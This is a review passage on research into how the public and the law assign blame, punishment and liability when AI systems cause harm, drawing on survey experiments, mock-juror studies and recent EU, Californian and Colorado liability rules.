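Working with an AI system may also make a human seem more responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and it was unclear which member was at fault. They rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system rather than another human.

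This happened even when participants imagined being the human in the team. In the first study, they gave themselves 47.8 points when working with an AI system and 40.8 when working with a person. Nyilasy and colleagues linked the effect to a belief that the AI system had less autonomy. They measured this belief but did not vary it, so they could not establish that it caused the effect.

Studies conflict on whether blaming one party more means blaming another less. In a study by Meier and colleagues, greater blame of one agent was associated with less blame of the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. But when Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to their story, participants blamed the user less and the AI system about as much as before.

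Blame of the AI system was similarly stable in two experiments with 780 people, described in the 2026 conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync*. In the scenario, an AI system wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether a nurse had to approve the system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no control once it was running. Ratings of the AI system hardly changed, but ratings of the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board differed substantially depending on whether the nurse had any control.

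People hold an AI system more responsible when it does more of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a legal decision that had turned out badly. When the AI system had only searched and organised documents, participants rated its responsibility at an average of 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the human reviewer's at 5.56. When it had done most of the analysis and the human had checked mainly for obvious procedural errors, its average rose to 4.76 and the human's fell to 3.87. Liu and Li changed the system's work, the human's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so they cannot tell which of these affected the ratings. The hospital experiments suggest that the system's work mattered most for its rating, since changing only the nurse's control had almost no effect on how people judged the machine.

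## What do the findings mean for responsibility gaps and the law?

Lima's surveys are good evidence that many people want AI systems punished. They are weaker evidence that this wish conflicts with the law, because participants also wanted manufacturers, owners and programmers punished, and courts can already hold people and companies liable. The surveys cannot show whether lawmakers should respond to the wish, which depends on what punishment and compensation are for and how much weight public opinion deserves when it seems mistaken.

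### Does it matter if the public and the law disagree?

Danaher worried about what would happen if people wanted someone punished for a robot's act but nobody deserved it. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replied that the wish to punish does not justify punishment, and that people have some control over it. If he is right, a survey showing how common the wish is would not give anyone a reason to act on it.

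In *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, Sætra (2021) doubts that the responsibility gap exists. He argues that complexity creates the illusion that a machine's actions are mysterious and beyond anyone's control. Excusing designers on that ground would create a moral hazard, since they would have less reason to build systems they can predict. In his view, people who choose to deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for that choice. He also holds that a conflict between people's intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions.

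Lima and his co-authors answer both critics in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They argue that the conflict with public opinion could remain even if philosophers closed the responsibility and retribution gaps, because a victim convinced that the designer is responsible could still want the robot punished too. But they accept that the public may need to learn restraint, as Kraaijeveld suggests, and leave open whether the conflict threatens any institution. Their survey could not settle this because it did not ask participants whether they would trust the courts less if a machine went unpunished.

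In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) point out that public fears influenced the regulation of genetically modified organisms. They suggest that liability rules people find wrong could slow the adoption of useful AI systems. This is a reason for lawmakers to know what people think, but it supports explaining an unpopular rule as much as changing it.

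### From punishing robots to sharing liability

Lima's position on what the law should do has changed. In 2020, Lima and colleagues treated the punishment gap as a problem that lawmakers might have to solve by finding ways to punish machines. They suggested that a self-driving taxi could keep part of each fare, so that a court could take the money if the taxi injured someone. Alternatively, the law could require every autonomous system to hold insurance. Premiums would depend on the system's safety record, and the least safe systems would become too expensive to run. The researchers argued that this might also satisfy the desire for retribution if the public saw the premiums as a burden on the machine.

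Both schemes could compensate victims, but it is hard to see how either would punish a taxi. The taxi's owner would otherwise receive the fares and would keep any money saved on premiums, so the owner would bear the cost and have the incentive to make the taxi safer. Letting the taxi keep its fares would also mean letting it own assets, the idea that participants in the same survey opposed most.

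The researchers wrote that the punishment gap would be "dealt with" if the public believed machines were being punished, even if the legal system did not. Punishment would then be a kind of performance, and perhaps an unconvincing one, since most participants doubted that a machine could suffer. The researchers also cited psychological evidence that people hold on to a desire for revenge more strongly when the wrongdoer has been punished, and inferred that punishing machines might help victims move on. That evidence seems to suggest the opposite, unless victims don't see punishing a machine as real punishment.

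Even in 2020, the researchers insisted that humans should remain liable alongside machines, but they suggested that the manufacturer of a fully autonomous robot might be less liable. Their participants, however, assigned manufacturers more punishment when the machine was autonomous.

By November 2021 the team had abandoned these remedies. They wrote that making AI systems legal persons with duties "does not seem a viable path" for regulation, and they declined to defend punishing machines. Since participants had held everyone associated with a machine responsible, the researchers proposed sharing liability among everyone involved in deploying it, with joint and several liability as a starting point. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full compensation from any one of the liable parties, which protects the victim if the others cannot pay.

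The survey supports this proposal only loosely. Participants rated each associate separately, so they could assign more punishment to the programmer without assigning less to the manufacturer, and they never had to divide a sum of money. The researchers also did not ask whether a company that was slightly at fault should pay all the damages when the other parties are bankrupt, which is the controversial part of joint and several liability.

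The change brought Lima closer to the opponents of electronic personhood. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reports that Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that the costs of electronic personhood outweigh its benefits, partly because machines could become liability shields. Keeping humans liable as well, as Lima proposed in 2020, would reduce this danger, but would not remove it if people blamed the company less whenever they also blamed the machine. Meier and colleagues found such a trade-off between two agents, though other experiments have not.

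In *Who Pays for AI Injury?*, Diamantis (2020) observes that algorithms are not people and that many important ones are not products either, so existing liability rules can fail to cover the harm they do. He argues that modestly extending the principles of corporate liability would close much of this gap without creating a new legal person.

### Would victims be satisfied?

Victims may receive compensation from a liable company and still not get what they want. In *Revenge Against Robots* (2018), the legal scholar Christina Mulligan argued that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. If she is right, a person injured by a robot might remain dissatisfied after a court punishes the robot's developer. Mulligan therefore proposed ways of punishing robots directly.

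Ungless and colleagues call this possible shortfall a "satisfaction gap", their term for any case in which the legal response to harm by AI, whether it targets the machine or a human, fails to meet public expectations. Punishing the machine might not close the gap. People may not regard deleting a program as harming it, and it is unclear what a court should delete when a system exists in many copies. Eng and Yam also found that people felt less satisfied after punishing a machine than after punishing a human.

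The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch propose designating a "responsible person" who would be liable for an AI system's crimes. They accept that punishing AI could express condemnation and deter other developers, but think the drawbacks outweigh these benefits. Their proposal would give the courts a defendant, but it would not address Mulligan's concern about victims or Danaher's point that naming someone in advance does not make that person culpable.

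It is also unclear which of people's reactions the law should try to satisfy. Ungless and colleagues compare Lima's survey with an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. People may therefore punish a machine on impulse and reject the punishment on reflection. Kraaijeveld's argument would support following the reflective judgement, while Mulligan's concern for victims is a reason to give the impulse some weight.

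Ungless and colleagues propose research questions and do not report new data. Ferdig and Mishra's experiment involved an unfair split of money in a game, which may be weak evidence of how people react to a death. Nobody has yet shown that victims of serious harm by AI feel worse when only humans are held responsible for it.

### Who do people expect to pay?

People's expectations are closer to existing law when the question is about money. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in legal damages. They used 37 scenarios from *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, because earlier research had covered only a narrow set of harms.

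Participants expected both users and developers to pay, but developers to pay more. The amounts varied widely between scenarios and depended partly on how morally wrong the event seemed and whether it had victims. In *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a book chapter that also draws on the survey about personhood, Lima and Cha specify that people expected developers to bear the largest share in most cases.

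These results fit shared liability better than the punishment ratings do, because participants had to state how much each party should pay. But the study was about damages from users and developers, so it doesn't show whether people would be content with payment alone or would also want something done to the machine.

Developers may be able to influence where the blame goes. In their 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues argued that developers can seem less responsible when their AI systems give reasons for decisions. A system that gives reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame. Its explanations may also make the people it judges seem to have more control than they do. For example, a bank's system might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she lacked collateral. This suggests that she could get the loan by offering collateral, even though she has none. Lima and colleagues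 feared that companies would exploit such impressions. They called for binding regulation and for models that people can understand without an explanation added afterwards.

Experiments that Lima and colleagues published the following year did not support part of this argument. Explanations as such made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI system, its developer or its user. The experiments did not measure blame of the person the system had judged, so the concern that blame may fall on the person harmed remained untested.

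### Where does the blame go when a machine cannot bear it?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in American tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for injuries. A jury may divide fault between the victim and the defendants, but it cannot assign any to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. The researchers wanted to know how jurors who blame the system divide fault between the victim and the defendants.

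The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories, which concerned a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. They were then told that the system could bear no fault and asked to divide it again.

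Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 36% said the AI system was at least partly at fault in at least one. They did so in about 40% of judgements of the leaked manuscript but under 10% of judgements of the weight-loss plan. People who saw everyday AI systems as more capable of planning or feeling were hardly more likely to blame one. Some participants may have blamed the system only because the researchers listed it as an option.

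Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. They then dealt with the system's 15% differently. The table shows their new divisions and what these would mean for a victim who had lost $100,000, if the victim's own fault reduces the compensation and each defendant pays only for its share.

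| | Victim's fault | Deployer's fault | User's fault | Victim can claim in total | Deployer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participant A moved the AI system's whole share to the deployer. Participant B scaled up the other three parties' shares proportionally to total 100%, so a 40% share, for example, became about 47% (40 divided by 85). Participant C reduced the deployer's share and added 15 points to the victim's and 10 to the user's. Under participant C's division, the victim would receive $15,000 less compensation than under participant A's, and would collect only $30,000 if the user had no money.

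Nguyen and colleagues call this shift blame leakage. How common it is depends on what the deployer ought to have absorbed. If the deployer should take all of the AI system's share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the system some fault. It went to the victim alone in 23 of them, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. But this count includes people like participant B, who did not favour the deployer over anyone else. When the researchers counted only leakage beyond proportional rescaling, the number fell to 26 of 95. (They left out two judgements that had given the system all of the fault, because these cannot be rescaled.)

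The smaller figure is the better evidence that people shifted blame towards victims and users, but some of these participants may just have changed their minds when they answered again. The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task with the AI system still on the list, so it is unclear how often this happened.

The results concern compensation for unintended harm. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted the AI system punished, and a person can assign it 15% of the fault without wanting anything to happen to it. The results also don't show how satisfied participants were after moving the blame elsewhere. One participant wrote that if a machine cannot be held accountable, its creator should bear the burden. This suggests that at least some people accept a human substitute more readily than Mulligan expected.

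Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim in participant C's version could then collect the full $75,000 from the deployer, but not the $15,000 they lost by receiving more of the blame.

Jurors who knew about this rule might invent some fault for a wealthy company so that the victim got paid. The researchers tested this by explaining different liability rules and showing participants how their division of fault would affect the payments. Participants changed their verdicts enough to trigger or avoid a rule in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. In one case, a participant reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. The researchers did not reveal whether any party could afford to pay,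 so jurors who knew that the user was penniless might behave differently.

### What the law now provides

Recent legislation holds people and companies responsible for AI systems without making the systems legal persons. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products released from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict but still requires a defect in the product. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. This resembles what Lima and his co-authors suggested in 2021, but it covers the businesses behind a product and not everyone involved in using it.

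A California law signed in October 2025 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the statute is narrow, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination in important decisions that automated systems influence, and divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. Courts can also apply older rules. Ungless and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada was as responsible for what its chatbot told a customer as for the content of its website.

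Lima has continued to study public opinion of European law, and lists a 2026 survey with three co-authors, *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, on the risks and regulation of AI systems. The Act mainly sets requirements for systems according to the risk they pose, while liability law governs compensation. Public agreement with the Act would therefore not show that people accept the rules on who pays compensation.

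These laws narrow the responsibility gap for compensation, but they do not give criminal courts anyone to convict. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, use the term "hard AI crime" for harmful acts by AI systems that no human planned or could foresee. In such cases, no human has the guilty mind needed for a conviction. A court might still order a company to pay, but the people in Lima's surveys who wanted punishment might not accept payment in its place.
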